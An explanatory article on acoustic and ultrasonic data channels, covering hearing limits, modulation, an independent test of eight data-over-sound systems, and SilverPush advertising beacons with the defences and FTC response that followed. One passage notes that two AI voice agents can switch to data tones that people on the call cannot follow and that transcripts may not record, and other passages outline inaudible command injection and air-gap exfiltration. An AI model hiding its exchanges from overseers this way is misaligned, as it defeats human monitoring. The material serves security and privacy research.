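# Acoustic and ultrasonic data channels in AI-enabled devices

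## How devices send data through sound

Data-over-sound means sending digital data through the air from a loudspeaker to a microphone. Phones, laptops, smart speakers and many watches contain both, so with the right software two of them can exchange data without a cable or shared network. Some systems use audible tones, while others use pitches close to or above the upper limit of human hearing. These higher pitches particularly interest security researchers because a person standing beside the devices may not notice the transmission.

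Many everyday uses are harmless. Webex, Cisco's video-meeting service, uses ultrasound to connect people to meeting-room equipment. The room device plays an inaudible token, a short piece of data, through its loudspeakers. The Webex app on a laptop or phone records the token through the microphone and decodes it to get the details it needs to reach the room device over the network. The shared screen then travels over an ordinary encrypted connection. Pairing is usually automatic, according to troubleshooting advice from Webex (2025), so many people have probably used an ultrasonic data link without knowing it. Barco, which makes wireless presentation equipment, has a similar feature that adds the meeting room's name to the app's list of rooms. The feature requires microphone permission, according to Barco's *3.4.3.3 PresentSense*.

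Google built near-ultrasound into Nearby, its platform for linking devices that are close together. *Ultrasonic Communication Using Consumer Hardware* (Getreuer, Gnegy and colleagues, 2018) explains that near-ultrasound suits this use because walls reflect most of its energy, so a phone that receives a token is probably in the same room as the phone that sent it. Radio signals such as Wi-Fi pass through walls, so receiving one doesn't show that two phones share a room. Other developers have used the same property of sound for payments between phones, door access and smart speaker setup, according to the review of the field in *Evaluating Acoustic Data Transmission Schemes for Ad-Hoc Communication Between Nearby Smart Devices* (Putz, Fortmann and colleagues, 2026). However, the token is broadcast, so any other microphone in the room can record it too.

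### Frequency and the limits of hearing

Sound is a rapid rise and fall of air pressure. Its frequency, which people perceive as pitch, is the number of those cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz) or kilohertz (kHz, thousands of hertz). Young people with healthy hearing can hear frequencies from roughly 20 Hz to 20 kHz. Ultrasound is sound above about 20 kHz. Near-ultrasound is the band from roughly 17 to 22 kHz, which most adults hear poorly or not at all but which ordinary devices can often play and record.

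The upper limit of human hearing falls with age, starting early. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2021), in *Extended high-frequency audiometry in healthy adults with different age groups*, played pure tones through headphones to 162 healthy adults and counted how many ears responded at each frequency.

| Age group | 14 kHz | 16 kHz | 18 kHz | 20 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–30 | 100% | 100% | 78.3% | 52.2% |
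| 31–40 | 96.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% |
| 41–50 | 79.5% | 38.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 51–60 | 59.0% | 30.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 61–70 | 45.2% | 16.1% | 0% | 0% |

These groups are small, with only 23 people in the youngest, and come from a single medical centre. The volunteers also had better hearing than the general public, because the researchers excluded smokers and anyone with a history of noise exposure or ear disease. They heard the tones through headphones, which deliver sound more directly than a phone across a room does. Both differences suggest that the table overstates how many people would notice a near-ultrasonic signal in daily life.

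About half of the youngest ears in the study responded at 20 kHz. Whether a signal is audible therefore depends on the listener, and one that a fifty-year-old cannot hear may annoy a student nearby. The study included no children. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a study of inaudible commands to voice assistants, ruled out the band from 18 to 20 kHz for such commands because children can still hear it.

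### From the air to the software

A sound has to pass through several pieces of hardware before any program can use it. The first is the microphone, which in most phones is a tiny component with a thin, flexible membrane beside a fixed plate. The two together hold an electric charge. Air pressure bends the membrane, which changes its distance from the plate and produces a small voltage that follows the shape of the sound wave. An amplifier makes this voltage larger. A low-pass filter then lets the lower frequencies through and is meant to remove everything above about 20 kHz. Finally, an analogue-to-digital converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores each measurement as a number.

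That list of numbers is the recording, and software handles every step after it. Zhang and colleagues describe how a voice assistant's software discards frequencies outside the audible range and passages too faint to recognise. It then waits for a wake word such as "Alexa", turns the speech that follows into text, and carries out the command if it matches one the device accepts. A data-over-sound app searches the same kind of recording for tones instead of words.

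Software receives only the output of the analog-to-digital converter, so it cannot inspect what happened to the sound before that point. If the microphone or amplifier distorts the sound, the software processes the distorted version as if it were the original. The attack that Zhang and colleagues built depends on microphone nonlinearity, a distortion that creates frequencies absent from the incoming sound.

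The converter also sets a hard limit on pitch. Its sampling rate is the number of measurements it makes each second, and a recording can hold only frequencies below half that rate:

highest frequency < sampling rate ÷ 2

The reason is that a wave goes up and down once per cycle, and the converter needs more than two measurements per cycle to follow it. Three common rates show the effect:

- A rate of 8 kHz keeps sound below 4 kHz.
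- A rate of 16 kHz keeps sound below 8 kHz.
- A rate of 44.1 kHz keeps sound below 22.05 kHz.

Speech remains intelligible at all of these rates, but only the last has room for near-ultrasound.

If a tone above half the sampling rate reaches the converter, it appears in the recording at a false, lower pitch, an effect called aliasing. For example, at a sampling rate of 8 kHz, a 5 kHz tone produces the measurements cos(2π × 5n/8) for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A 3 kHz tone produces cos(2π × 3n/8), which gives identical values because 5n/8 and 3n/8 add up to the whole number n. The two tones therefore can't be distinguished from the recording, so a filter has to remove the high tone before it reaches the converter. Software that later reduces a recording to a lower sampling rate needs a filter for the same reason.

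Phones generally record at rates high enough to capture near-ultrasound. Android 17 requires any device with a microphone to offer recording at 8, 11.025, 16, 44.1 and 48 kHz, and to apply an anti-aliasing filter whenever it produces one of these rates by downsampling. Audio for voice recognition must first be recorded at 44.1 or 48 kHz. A 19 kHz tone can therefore be present in the original recording of a spoken request but missing from the file after an app converts it to 16 kHz, so someone who examines only the converted file will not find the tone.

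Even with a suitable sampling rate, a phone's hardware may perform poorly at near-ultrasonic frequencies. Manufacturers build phone loudspeakers for music and speech, and their output often weakens towards 20 kHz. Under Android's *7.8. Audio* requirements for version 12.1, a phone that declares support for near-ultrasound may have a microphone response up to 15 decibels weaker between 18.5 and 20 kHz than at 2 kHz, and a loudspeaker response up to 40 decibels weaker. Those gaps correspond to factors of about 30 and 10,000 in power, so a phone can meet the requirements while playing near-ultrasound very faintly. Android also has a standard test of this capability, described in *Near ultrasound tests*, in which one phone plays the sound and a second phone records it.

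### How tones carry bits

Computers store data as bits, which are 0s and 1s. To send bits through the air, a program needs two sounds that a receiver can tell apart. The simplest scheme divides time into equal slots and plays a higher tone for 1 and a lower tone for 0. The receiving program measures the energy at each pitch in each slot and records the bit for the stronger one. Another scheme keeps the pitch constant and varies the loudness, with a loud slot for 1 and a quiet slot for 0. Changing a signal to represent data is called modulation, and recovering the data is called demodulation. Dial-up modems, whose name combines the two words, used tones to send data over telephone lines.

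A larger set of tones carries more data per slot. With four distinct pitches, each slot carries two bits (00, 01, 10 or 11), and with sixteen it carries four. In general, each sound from a set of M distinguishable sounds carries log₂ M bits. But the sounds in a larger set are more alike, so a smaller disturbance can make the receiver confuse them.

Software can do all of this. In the model Putz and colleagues use for every system they study, the sending program turns bits into an ordinary audio file, a loudspeaker plays it, a microphone records the sound as a second audio file, and the receiving program turns that file back into bits. Any app allowed to play sound can send data this way, and any app with permission to use the microphone can receive it.

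Echoes can interfere with the data on its way from the speaker to the microphone. The microphone receives each tone directly and then again as reflections from the desk, ceiling and walls. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so a reflection that travels 3.4 metres farther than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later. If each slot lasts 10 milliseconds, the echo of a 1 overlaps the 0 that follows it, and the receiver measures energy at both pitches. Indoors, echoes can spread over tens of milliseconds. Putz and colleagues found that a phone's position and orientation changed the error rate even within one room.

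Speech, traffic and machinery add noise at many frequencies, and a sudden bang or the scrape of a phone on a table can drown out several slots at once. Near-ultrasound avoids much of the noise that people make, but the band is narrow, less than 4 kHz wide on ordinary devices, and different phones play and record it unevenly. Designers add extra bits, calculated from the message, that let the receiver detect and sometimes correct errors. They can also leave time for echoes to fade before the next tone starts.

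Both remedies take time, which helps explain why commercial products typically send only 10 to 100 bits per second. At 100 bits per second, a 16-bit identifier takes about a sixth of a second to send, while a 4,096-bit encryption key takes 41 seconds. The Webex design suits these limits because it sends only a short token through the air and sends the rest over the network. The same limits apply to attackers, who can send a password through sound far more easily than a collection of documents.

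### Covert channels, side channels and related terms

A covert channel is a path for deliberately sending information where the system's owner did not intend or expect communication. The computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973. One of his examples was the load that a program places on a shared computer, which a second program can observe and read as a signal. The *covert channel* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as an unintended or unauthorised channel through which "two cooperating entities" pass information in violation of the security policy, and limits it to channels within one system. Researchers who work on isolated computers also apply the term to signals between separate machines, and this wider sense is the useful one for sound.

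A side channel is information that a device gives away unintentionally, for example through the hum a computer makes while it works. Keyboards also make slightly different noises as someone types, and an eavesdropper with a recording may be able to work out the keys. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack* entry lists acoustic emissions alongside timing and power consumption as leaks that an attacker could exploit, and The CyberWire's *acoustic cryptanalysis* entry covers attackers who defeat encryption using the sounds of keyboards or internal hardware. A covert channel differs in that the signal is sent deliberately, as when malware makes a computer emit tones.

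Published work does not always keep to this distinction. A well-known paper on advertising beacons, cited in DShield's network-security post *Do you hear Laurel or Yanny or is it On-Off Keying?*, has "Ultrasonic Side Channels" in its title, although beacons transmit deliberately.

Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary one. For example, two prisoners might agree that a sentence with an even number of words stands for 0 and one with an odd number stands for 1. The guard knows about their letters and has permission to read them, but finds only family news and misses the second message. With a covert channel, by contrast, the guard does not know that the path exists. The categories can overlap. An identifier mixed into the soundtrack of an advert has an innocent cover, as in steganography, but it goes unnoticed because of its pitch and doesn't need to be disguised as music or speech.

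Command injection has a different purpose from any of these. The attacker wants the receiving device to do something, such as place a call or open a web page, and sends an instruction that the device treats as its user's own. The receiving device is not a willing partner in the scheme, so NIST's phrase about cooperating entities does not fit. (Programmers also use "command injection" for attacks that slip instructions into text fields on websites. The principle is the same, but in the cases here the instruction arrives through a microphone.)

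### Who controls the sender and the receiver

The same signal can be a convenience or an attack, depending on who controls the sending and receiving devices and who does not know about the signal.

| Arrangement | Who controls the sender | Who controls the receiver | Who is unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking beacon | An advertiser, shop or tracking company | The tracking company, through code in an app on someone's phone | The phone's owner |
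| Leak between two compromised devices | The attacker, through malware on an isolated computer | The attacker, through malware on a nearby phone or computer | The owners of both devices |
| Command injected into a victim's device | The attacker, with a loudspeaker of their own | The victim, whose device is working normally | The victim |
| Two willing AI agents | The operator of one agent | The operator of the other agent | Possibly nobody, although people listening cannot follow the tones |

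An ultrasonic beacon is a short inaudible identifier that a television, web page or shop loudspeaker plays for a listening app to recognise. DShield gives the example of SilverPush, a marketing product that tracked users through signals embedded in adverts. Every phone in range receives the same identifier, so the beacon itself contains nothing private. The privacy problem arises when the app reports that a particular phone was near a particular advert at a particular time. Technically, the beacon is almost the same as the Webex token, but a Webex user has opened the app to join a meeting, whereas the owner of a tracked phone may have installed a game or a shopping app and never learned why it used the microphone.

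The leak between two compromised devices concerns computers behind an air gap, meaning they are physically separated from the internet and other outside networks. In *Mind The Gap*, Guri (2024) divides such an attack into three phases: getting malware into the isolated network, collecting data there, and exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of that data. Sound is used only for exfiltration, so the malware has to arrive by another route, such as an infected USB drive, tampered equipment from a supplier or a dishonest employee. Guri describes malicious code that sends a stored fingerprint as inaudible sound to a smartphone several metres away, which passes it on to the attacker. This is difficult because the attacker needs both a foothold on a well-guarded computer and a receiver close enough to record the sound. Defenders also have several chances to stop the attack before any sound is sent.

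Sending an inaudible command requires much less of the attacker. Zhang and colleagues assume someone who never touches the target device or installs anything on it, but who knows the device's model and can place or carry a loudspeaker nearby. The owner may be in the room, with the phone in a pocket or face down on the desk. Antivirus software has no malicious program to find, because the voice assistant is working as designed. The device is vulnerable because it accepts any sound that resembles a valid request, whoever produced it.

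Two AI agents can exchange data through sound without an attacker being involved. A voice agent is an AI system that takes spoken input and can act through tools, apps or calls. If two of them meet on a telephone call, and their operators have equipped both for it, they can stop speaking and exchange the rest of their information as data tones. The tones may be audible, but a person on the line hears only unintelligible chirping, and the transcript, the text that speech recognition produces from the audio, may contain no usable record of the exchange. The tones are an ordinary data link if both operators installed and expected them, but would be a covert channel if neither operator had planned for them.

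## An independent test of eight data-over-sound systems

Beacons, leaks and links between AI agents all depend on how much data sound can carry and how far. Published data rates vary widely. Research papers often report 500 to 10,000 bits per second, and one reports 32,000, while typical commercial products reach 10 to 100. In February 2026, Putz and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt published the first independent comparison of data-over-sound systems on ordinary phones.

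The team first looked for software to test. A database search returned 631 papers from 2000 to 2022, and 31 of these described a system that could send general data between ordinary devices. None of the 31 linked to its source code, so the team emailed every author. Six replied, and three of them sent working programs. A fourth program, from a paper that reported 4,900 bits per second, crashed on current versions of Android. The other two groups no longer had their programs. Outsiders therefore had no easy way to check the high figures.

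The team rebuilt three more systems from their published descriptions, including the one in Google's Nearby. They also added the audible and inaudible versions of ggwave, an open-source library that AI agents later used to switch from speech to tones, bringing the total to eight. The team filled gaps in the published descriptions with educated guesses, so a poor result for a rebuilt system may be partly due to the rebuilding. In 2025 the team released its own code and 11,900 recordings as a *Replication Package* (Putz, Fortmann and colleagues, 2025), so other researchers can check the results or try better receivers on the same sounds.

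### How the tests worked

In every test, one phone sent random data to another using the system's own software. The researchers repeated each test at least 20 times and made more than 11,000 phone transmissions. Twenty repeats are enough to identify a bad system, but a link that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

The team tested the systems at distances from 5 cm to 40 m. They ran the tests up to 5 m in both an office and an anechoic chamber, whose walls absorb sound so that there are almost no echoes, and those at 10 m and beyond in the corridor next to the office. They also tried 21 pairings of five phone models, released between 2015 and 2021 at prices from €349 to €1,300. In the noise tests, a loudspeaker near the receiving phone played recordings of a café, a railway station and a market. In other tests, someone clapped, slid the phone around on a table,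 or moved it in and out of a trouser pocket every two seconds.

A receiver can get some bits of a message wrong or fail to recover the message at all, and the usual error measures don't capture both kinds of failure well. Suppose half of all messages arrive with one wrong bit in every hundred and the other half can't be decoded. The bit error rate is 1% because it excludes the lost messages, while the packet error rate, the share of messages with any error, is 100%. Putz and colleagues used a measure they called the total error rate, which counts a lost message as 100% wrong and gives an average of 50.5% in this example.

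### Range and reliability

Before using phones, the team tested each system with a studio loudspeaker and a measurement microphone half a metre apart. Seven systems made few or no errors and went on to the phone tests. The eighth, HRCSS, failed badly, and the team traced the problem to faulty code for finding the start of a message. HRCSS's developers had supplied a different version from the one they described using in their own tests, so the result is weak evidence about the underlying design.

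| System | Audible to most adults? | Bits per second | Result in ordinary indoor spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's scheme (2015) | No | 15 | Reliable to 40 m |
| DigitalVoices | Yes | 80 | Too many errors for practical use |
| Nearby (rebuilt) | No | 84 | Good within 1 m, but not with every pair of phones |
| ggwave, audible | Yes | 268 | Worked to 1 m in quiet rooms |
| ggwave, inaudible | No | 268 | Worked to 20 m |
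| HRCSS | No | 500 | Not tested on phones |
| Gonçalves's scheme | Yes | 600 | Low error rate only within about 10 cm |
| PriWhisper (rebuilt) | Yes | 729 | Low error rate only within about 10 cm |

The two systems with the longest range were both inaudible, which matters for security because a hidden signal need not be weaker or less reliable than an audible one. The two ggwave versions run at the same rate, but the audible one stopped decoding beyond 1 m in the office. It worked almost perfectly up to 5 m in the anechoic chamber, so the office's echoes and background noise probably caused the failures. Recordings of public places made the audible version unusable even at 50 cm but did not affect the inaudible version, which avoids most such noise.

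Lee's scheme, which uses chirps (tones that slide up or down in pitch), delivered over 98% of its messages intact at 10, 20 and 40 m. Its designers had reported over 97% at 10 and 25 m, so the independent test supports their claim. The inaudible version of ggwave began to lose messages at 40 m. These long-range figures all come from one pair of phones facing each other in a quiet corridor 2 m wide. Sound may carry differently across a large open office, and the team did not test the systems with background noise at long range.

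Getreuer and colleagues at Google found Nearby reliable at 2 m and often usable at 10 m, but the Darmstadt version became unreliable beyond 1 m. The Google team sent every message three times and used the copies to correct errors, while the Darmstadt team sent longer messages, sent them only once and used different phones. The same two phones at the same distance also did much worse in a different office, so a range measured in one room is only a rough guide to the range in another.

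The choice of phones had a large effect on the faster systems. At 50 cm, the error rate of Gonçalves's scheme ranged from 5% for one pair to 32% for another. PriWhisper, which was designed for phones only a few centimetres apart, had an error rate as low as 3% with some pairs and failed completely with others. Clapping near the receiver ruined transmissions on both systems, but Lee's scheme, Nearby and the inaudible ggwave still worked.

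Only the pocket test badly affected every system. The phone was moving in and out of the pocket, so the test does not separate the effect of cloth from that of movement, and it may not predict results for a phone that stays in a pocket. People walking around a lecture room made no noticeable difference as long as the phones had a clear line between them.

### Why the faster systems failed

Echoes are the main obstacle. *High Data Rate Near-Ultrasonic Communication with Consumer Devices* (Tabak, Lin and Singer, 2021) cites a measurement in an office where echoes lasted up to 70 milliseconds with the devices 5 m apart. A simple system that waits for each echo to fade can play only about 14 tones per second (1 ÷ 0.07). With sixteen possible tones, each tone carries four bits, so the system sends 57 bits per second, well within the usual range for commercial products.

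Faster systems can't wait that long. PriWhisper changes tone every 2 milliseconds, so a reflection that travels only 69 cm farther than the direct sound overlaps the next tone. When the phones are almost touching, the receiver can still pick out the direct sound because it is much louder than any reflection, but across a desk the two are closer in strength.

Differences between phones make this worse. At the same volume setting, some phones in the Darmstadt tests were up to 30 decibels louder than others, a factor of 1,000 in power. Turning up the quieter ones helps only to a point, because most distorted the signal above about three-quarters of full volume. The links also run in one direction, so a receiver cannot signal the sender to transmit louder or more slowly.

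Movement also reduces the number of tones that fit into the narrow near-ultrasonic band. A phone carried towards the receiver at walking pace, about 1 metre per second, raises the pitch the receiver hears. Jones (2022), in *How near-ultrasonic audio adds spatial awareness to the Sonos system*, gives the calculation for a 19 kHz tone:

change in pitch = (1 ÷ 343) × 19,000 ≈ 55 Hz

If neighbouring tones were 50 Hz apart, the receiver would decode each tone as the next one up. Sonos, which makes home loudspeakers, therefore spaces its tones more widely and accepts a lower data rate.

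Better receivers can overcome some of these problems. Tabak and colleagues sent 4,000 bits per second between two laptops using near-ultrasound. Their receiver used a known stretch of signal to measure how the room distorted the sound, and corrected for it. There were no errors in either direction at distances up to 2 m. At 5 m, with both laptops at full volume, about 1% of bits were wrong in one direction. The known stretch took up 30% of the signal, leaving at most 2,800 bits per second for new data.

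The Darmstadt team did not test this system. The laptop results show that 268 bits per second is not a physical limit, but they come from only two transmissions at each distance with one pair of machines. Nobody has yet shown that the higher rate can be achieved across many devices and rooms, so 268 bits per second is a reasonable planning figure for ordinary phones, with a few thousand possible in favourable conditions.

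### What 268 bits per second can carry

The time a transfer takes is its size in bits divided by the data rate. At 268 bits per second:

- A 128-bit encryption key takes 128 ÷ 268 ≈ 0.5 seconds.
- A 10-kilobyte document is 80,000 bits and takes 299 seconds, or about five minutes.
- A terabyte, the capacity of a common laptop drive, is 8 trillion bits and takes about 946 years.

The table compares this with Lee's scheme and with the laptop experiment at its full 4,000 bits per second.

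| Data | At 15 bits/s | At 268 bits/s | At 4,000 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key, or a 16-character password | 8.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 4,096-bit key | 4.6 minutes | 15 seconds | 1 second |
| 10-kilobyte document | 89 minutes | 5 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 1-megabyte photograph | 6 days | 8 hours | 33 minutes |
| 1 terabyte | 16,900 years | 946 years | 63 years |

These are best-case times. According to the *ggwave* page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, the library transmits 8 to 16 bytes (64 to 128 bits) per second, depending on the settings. At those speeds, the ggwave times would be two to four times as long.

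Long files also have to be split up. *The Talking Robot* (Li, Kamalahasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that ggwave accepts at most 140 characters per message and that its receiver either decodes a message perfectly or drops it. A 10-kilobyte document therefore needs at least 72 messages. In a simulation with moderate noise, ggwave delivered 91% of short messages. If each of the 72 messages independently had a 91% chance of arriving, all of them would arrive on the first attempt only about once in 900 tries. A sender with no return channel would have to repeat everything, perhaps several times.

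Sound is therefore best suited to short but valuable secrets, such as passwords, encryption keys and account recovery codes. Stealing a key can be as serious as stealing the files it protects if the attacker already has an encrypted copy of them. Sending a page of text is also feasible, but sending databases, video or large document collections is not, even at the laptop rate.

Speech conveys about 35 to 40 bits of information per second, according to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on speech and working memory. Ordinary computer text is less compact, at eight bits per character, so someone speaking 150 words a minute produces roughly 120 bits of text per second. At 268 bits per second, a device could send a transcript of a conversation as it happened, but not the audio. ggwave sends plain text only about twice as fast as a person speaks, and no faster than speech at the speeds listed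 on its PyPI page.

The amount of data a sender can transfer depends as much on how long a receiver stays in range as on the speed of the link. A sender running continuously for 24 hours at 268 bits per second could transfer 2.9 megabytes, or several novels' worth of plain text. At 15 bits per second it could transfer 162 kilobytes. Someone assessing the risk to a computer therefore needs to know how long another device with a microphone stays nearby, which might be ten minutes for a visitor's phone or all week for a colleague's laptop on the next desk.

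Legitimate products such as Webex avoid the problem by sending only a short token by sound. The Sonos system exchanges its token in about 750 milliseconds, and in the first 500,000 setups the acoustic method saved a median of 38 seconds over the old procedure, according to Jones. The time saved is the company's own figure and doesn't show how often the exchange failed. PairSonic, a contact-sharing app from some of the Darmstadt researchers, uses audible sound to connect phones and set up a temporary Wi-Fi network, as emergenCITY's *Best Paper Award for Smartphone App PairSonic* describes. Malware on an isolated computer can't switch to a faster network, so it has to send all the data it steals over the slow acoustic channel.

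The Darmstadt study tested phones set up to communicate with each other, not malware. The phones stood on small tripods, usually facing each other, and played at a volume chosen to give a clear signal. A hidden sender might have a worse loudspeaker, an obstructed path or a need to stay quiet, any of which would reduce its range. It might also have hours to repeat a short message. The rates reported for leaks from air-gapped computers are generally low. For example, the survey *Ubiquitous Acoustic Sensing on Commodity IoT Devices* (2019) lists 20 bits per second at up to 20 m for an acoustic network built by Hanspach and Goetz. At that rate, sending a 128-bit key takes 6.4 seconds.

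## SilverPush and ultrasonic advertising beacons

Advertising beacons suit a slow channel because each one sends only an identifier, and a tracking company's database stores what it stands for. Several companies sold such systems in the mid-2010s. SilverPush, an Indian firm, planned to put beacons in television adverts so that phones could report which adverts their owners had seen. Shopkick gave people reward points for walking into shops that played its tones, and Lisnr sent messages and offers to crowds at festivals and sports matches. SilverPush claimed in 2015 to be tracking 18 million devices, according to *SoniControl* (Zeppelzauer, Ringot and Taurer, 2018), which describes an app that detects and jams ultrasonic signals.

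### From an advert to a profile

A tracking company supplies a package of code that recognises its beacons, and app developers add the package to games, shopping apps or anything else that can use the microphone. Mavroudis, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Privacy and Security of the Ultrasound Ecosystem*, describe how the system then works:

1. An advertiser gives its advert to the tracking company, which assigns the campaign a beacon.
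2. A television station or website plays the advert with the beacon mixed into the sound.
3. A nearby phone records the sound, and the code in the app turns the tones back into an identifier.
4. The app sends the identifier to the company's server, along with details that identify the phone.
5. The company looks up the identifier, adds the advert to that phone's profile and chooses later adverts to match.

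The company learns what someone watched without receiving any data from the television. If a programme contains several beacons, the reports also show how long the person kept watching, as Arp, Quiring and colleagues explain in *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*.

The company can also use these reports to link devices to each other. If a phone and a tablet both contain the code and report the same adverts at the same moments over many evenings, the company can infer that they share an owner, although they might belong to two people in the same room. A website can make a more direct link by playing an identifier created for a single visit. The phone that reports this identifier was almost certainly near the computer that opened the page. Arp and colleagues give the example of a site that displays a unique Bitcoin payment address and plays a matching beacon,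 which would connect the payment to the payer's phone.

Shopkick's in-store beacons identified both the shop and the position inside it, so a report from the phone showed its location more precisely than satellite positioning usually can indoors. Users had to turn on listening themselves, and it lasted only a few seconds.

Mavroudis and colleagues analyzed History GK, an Android app containing SilverPush's code, and found that it started automatically with the phone and listened for two seconds in every twenty, or 2.4 hours a day. When the app first ran, it also sent SilverPush the owner's phone number, location and Google account address over an unencrypted connection. The app gave users no notice beyond the standard request for microphone access, and they could opt out only by deleting it.

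### Searching apps, shops and television

SilverPush did not publish a list of the apps that contained its code, so Arp and colleagues built a tool to find them. They began with 21 known examples and picked out functions that the beacon detector needed. One was the Goertzel algorithm, which measures the strength of a single frequency with little computation. For each function, the tool stored the pairs of neighbouring bytes that appeared in every known version. It then moved a 100-byte window through the code of an unknown app and flagged the app if enough of the stored pairs appeared in the window. This method worked despite small differences between versions, but it could miss code written very differently.

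In December 2015 the team ran the tool on 1,320,822 Android apps submitted in one week to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It flagged 39 for SilverPush code, and the researchers confirmed each by hand. All came from India or the Philippines. They included apps for McDonald's and Krispy Kreme in the Philippines, and two others with between one and five million downloads each. The scan also found two apps with Lisnr's code and one with Shopkick's, all from those companies or their official partners.

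Researchers knew of six SilverPush apps in April 2015 and 234 by January 2017. Arp and colleagues concluded that use of the code was growing constantly. However, these figures come from different kinds of search. For the 2017 figure, the team looked up files that VirusTotal had already labelled as SilverPush, which gave 244 results, and removed 10 false matches. Some of the increase may therefore reflect better searching, and a file can remain in VirusTotal's collection after its developer has removed the code from the app's current version. Mavroudis and colleagues ran repeated searches of their own and saw the number of apps fall. They suggested that public criticism had led developers to drop the code, and that SilverPush's reported withdrawal from the US market had also contributed. The figure of 234 is best read as the number of examples found by early 2017, not the number of apps then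 in active use.

Arp and colleagues also looked for the beacons themselves. They found none in 140 hours of television they recorded from 38 channels in seven countries, and none on the 500 most popular websites worldwide, in India or in the Philippines. SilverPush had put receivers on people's phones, but the study found no proof that any broadcaster was sending signals to them.

This negative result has limits. Only 31 of the 140 hours came from India and the Philippines, where the apps were. The team recorded internet streams, and audio compression often removes very high frequencies. Several of the recorded channels contained nothing above 18 kHz, so any beacon in the original broadcast would have been lost before the recording. A phone running SilverPush's software beside a television playing one of those streams would also have had no beacon to detect.

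The researchers had more success in shops, recording Shopkick signals in four of the 35 they visited in two European cities. They also found Lisnr beacons in online recordings of events where the company had worked.

A separate experiment showed that television beacons could work if someone broadcast them. The team played videos containing beacons on a television at ordinary volume, two metres from three phones and two tablets. Every device detected at least 60% of the beacons, which is enough if an advert repeats its beacon several times. Twenty people aged 20 to 54 then watched ten minutes of video and tried to note each 18 kHz beacon. Nobody could do so reliably. Two participants in their twenties noticed 17 and 6 of the 26 beacons, and most of the others noticed few or none. But everyone heard the loudest beacons when there was no other sound. Speech and music can hide a tone that a listener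 would hear in silence, so hearing tests with pure tones overstate how noticeable a beacon is in an advert.

### Unmasking Tor users and forging beacons

Mavroudis and colleagues showed that a beacon could also identify someone trying to stay anonymous. The Tor network hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through several computers, but it does not control sound from a laptop's loudspeaker.

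In one test, a volunteer from the research team opened a web page in Tor Browser on a laptop. The page played a beacon, which the History GK app detected on a phone on the same desk. The phone then reported the beacon over its ordinary internet connection, along with identifiers linked to the owner's phone number and Google account. Anyone who had this report and knew which page had played the beacon could identify the anonymous visitor.

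The researchers intercepted the phone's reports themselves to avoid interfering with SilverPush's servers. A real attacker would need to get the same information from the tracking company, perhaps through a court order or a leak from the automated auctions that sell advertising space. The test therefore demonstrated the link between laptop and phone, but not that an attacker could get the information from the company. The attack also requires a phone with suitable code within range and a laptop with its sound on. The team told SilverPush and the Tor Project about the problem, and SilverPush acknowledged the weaknesses.

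Forging a beacon was easier, because the receiving app had no way to check who had sent it. Soon after Shopkick launched, users began sharing recordings of its shop tones so that others could collect reward points at home. Shopkick then compared the phone's reported location with the shop's, with limited success. Mavroudis and colleagues point out that someone could also replay an advert's beacon in a crowded café. Every phone there with the right code would report an advert its owner had never seen, which would corrupt the owners' profiles and could distort audience figures for a television programme.

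Replay could also expose private information. Adverts on a person's laptop often reflect their interests, and each beacon corresponds to a particular advert. A colleague at the next desk with a phone listening for beacons could collect them until the tracking company began sending the colleague similar adverts. The researchers describe this attack but give no separate test results for it.

Adding proof of origin to a beacon is difficult because beacons of the time commonly played only one character per second. If each character is one of 26 letters, it carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so a 128-bit authentication code would take about 27 seconds, almost all of a 30-second advert. A fixed code would also not stop replay, because a recording of the beacon would include the code.

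### Full microphone access and the proposed fixes

Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have access only to what it needs for its task. A beacon app needs only a narrow band of high frequencies, which contains almost nothing useful for understanding speech. Android had no permission for that band alone, so the app had to request full microphone access, which also let it record conversations. This also hurt honest developers, because a permission request from a shop-rewards app looked the same as one from an eavesdropping app.

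Mavroudis and colleagues built two defences. One was a Chrome extension that reduced sound above 18 kHz by 70 decibels, a factor of ten million in power, before it reached the loudspeakers. Users could still allow ultrasound from a particular tab. The extension could not filter sound from some older web technologies, such as Flash, and it had no effect on televisions or shop loudspeakers. Tor Browser is based on Firefox, so Tor users would have needed a different version.

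The second defence was a separate Android permission for ultrasound. In the team's modified version of Android, the system removed high frequencies before passing speech and other audible sound to an app with only ordinary microphone permission. The change took fewer than 100 lines of code. Most apps would work normally without the extra permission, so a request for it would give app stores a reason to examine the app more closely.

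An app that held both permissions would still receive speech along with the beacons. For the longer term, the researchers therefore proposed that Android itself detect beacons and pass only the identifier to the app, which would then not need microphone access. Each company had its own beacon format, so companies would have to agree on a common one. The change would protect conversations, but the researchers acknowledged that it would not prevent tracking, because an advertising company could still build a profile from the identifiers.

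### Warning letters and lawsuits

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced in March 2016 that its staff had written to 12 developers whose apps in the Google Play store appeared to contain SilverPush's code (FTC, 2016). The apps asked for microphone access without an obvious need for it, and did not tell users that they could monitor television viewing. The FTC warned that a developer could be breaking the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices if it stated or implied that its app did not collect viewing data when it did. The privacy group EPIC had already made two complaints about related tracking, and EPIC's *FTC Issues Warning on Cross-Device Tracking and Surveillance Apps* (2016) presents the letters as an apparent response to them.

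The letters were warnings and imposed no penalties, and the FTC noted SilverPush's public statement that its service was not in use in the United States. Within days, SilverPush announced that it had left the audio beacon business, according to Techdirt's *Silverpush Stops Using Sneaky, Inaudible TV Audio Tracking Beacons After FTC Warning*. The company also said that it had no active partnerships with US developers, according to Engadget's *SilverPush claims its TV monitoring app didn't snoop on you* (2016). Mavroudis and colleagues observed that the company gave no information about developers in other countries. This omission was important because the apps that Arp and colleagues found in their December 2015 scan all came from India and the Philippines.

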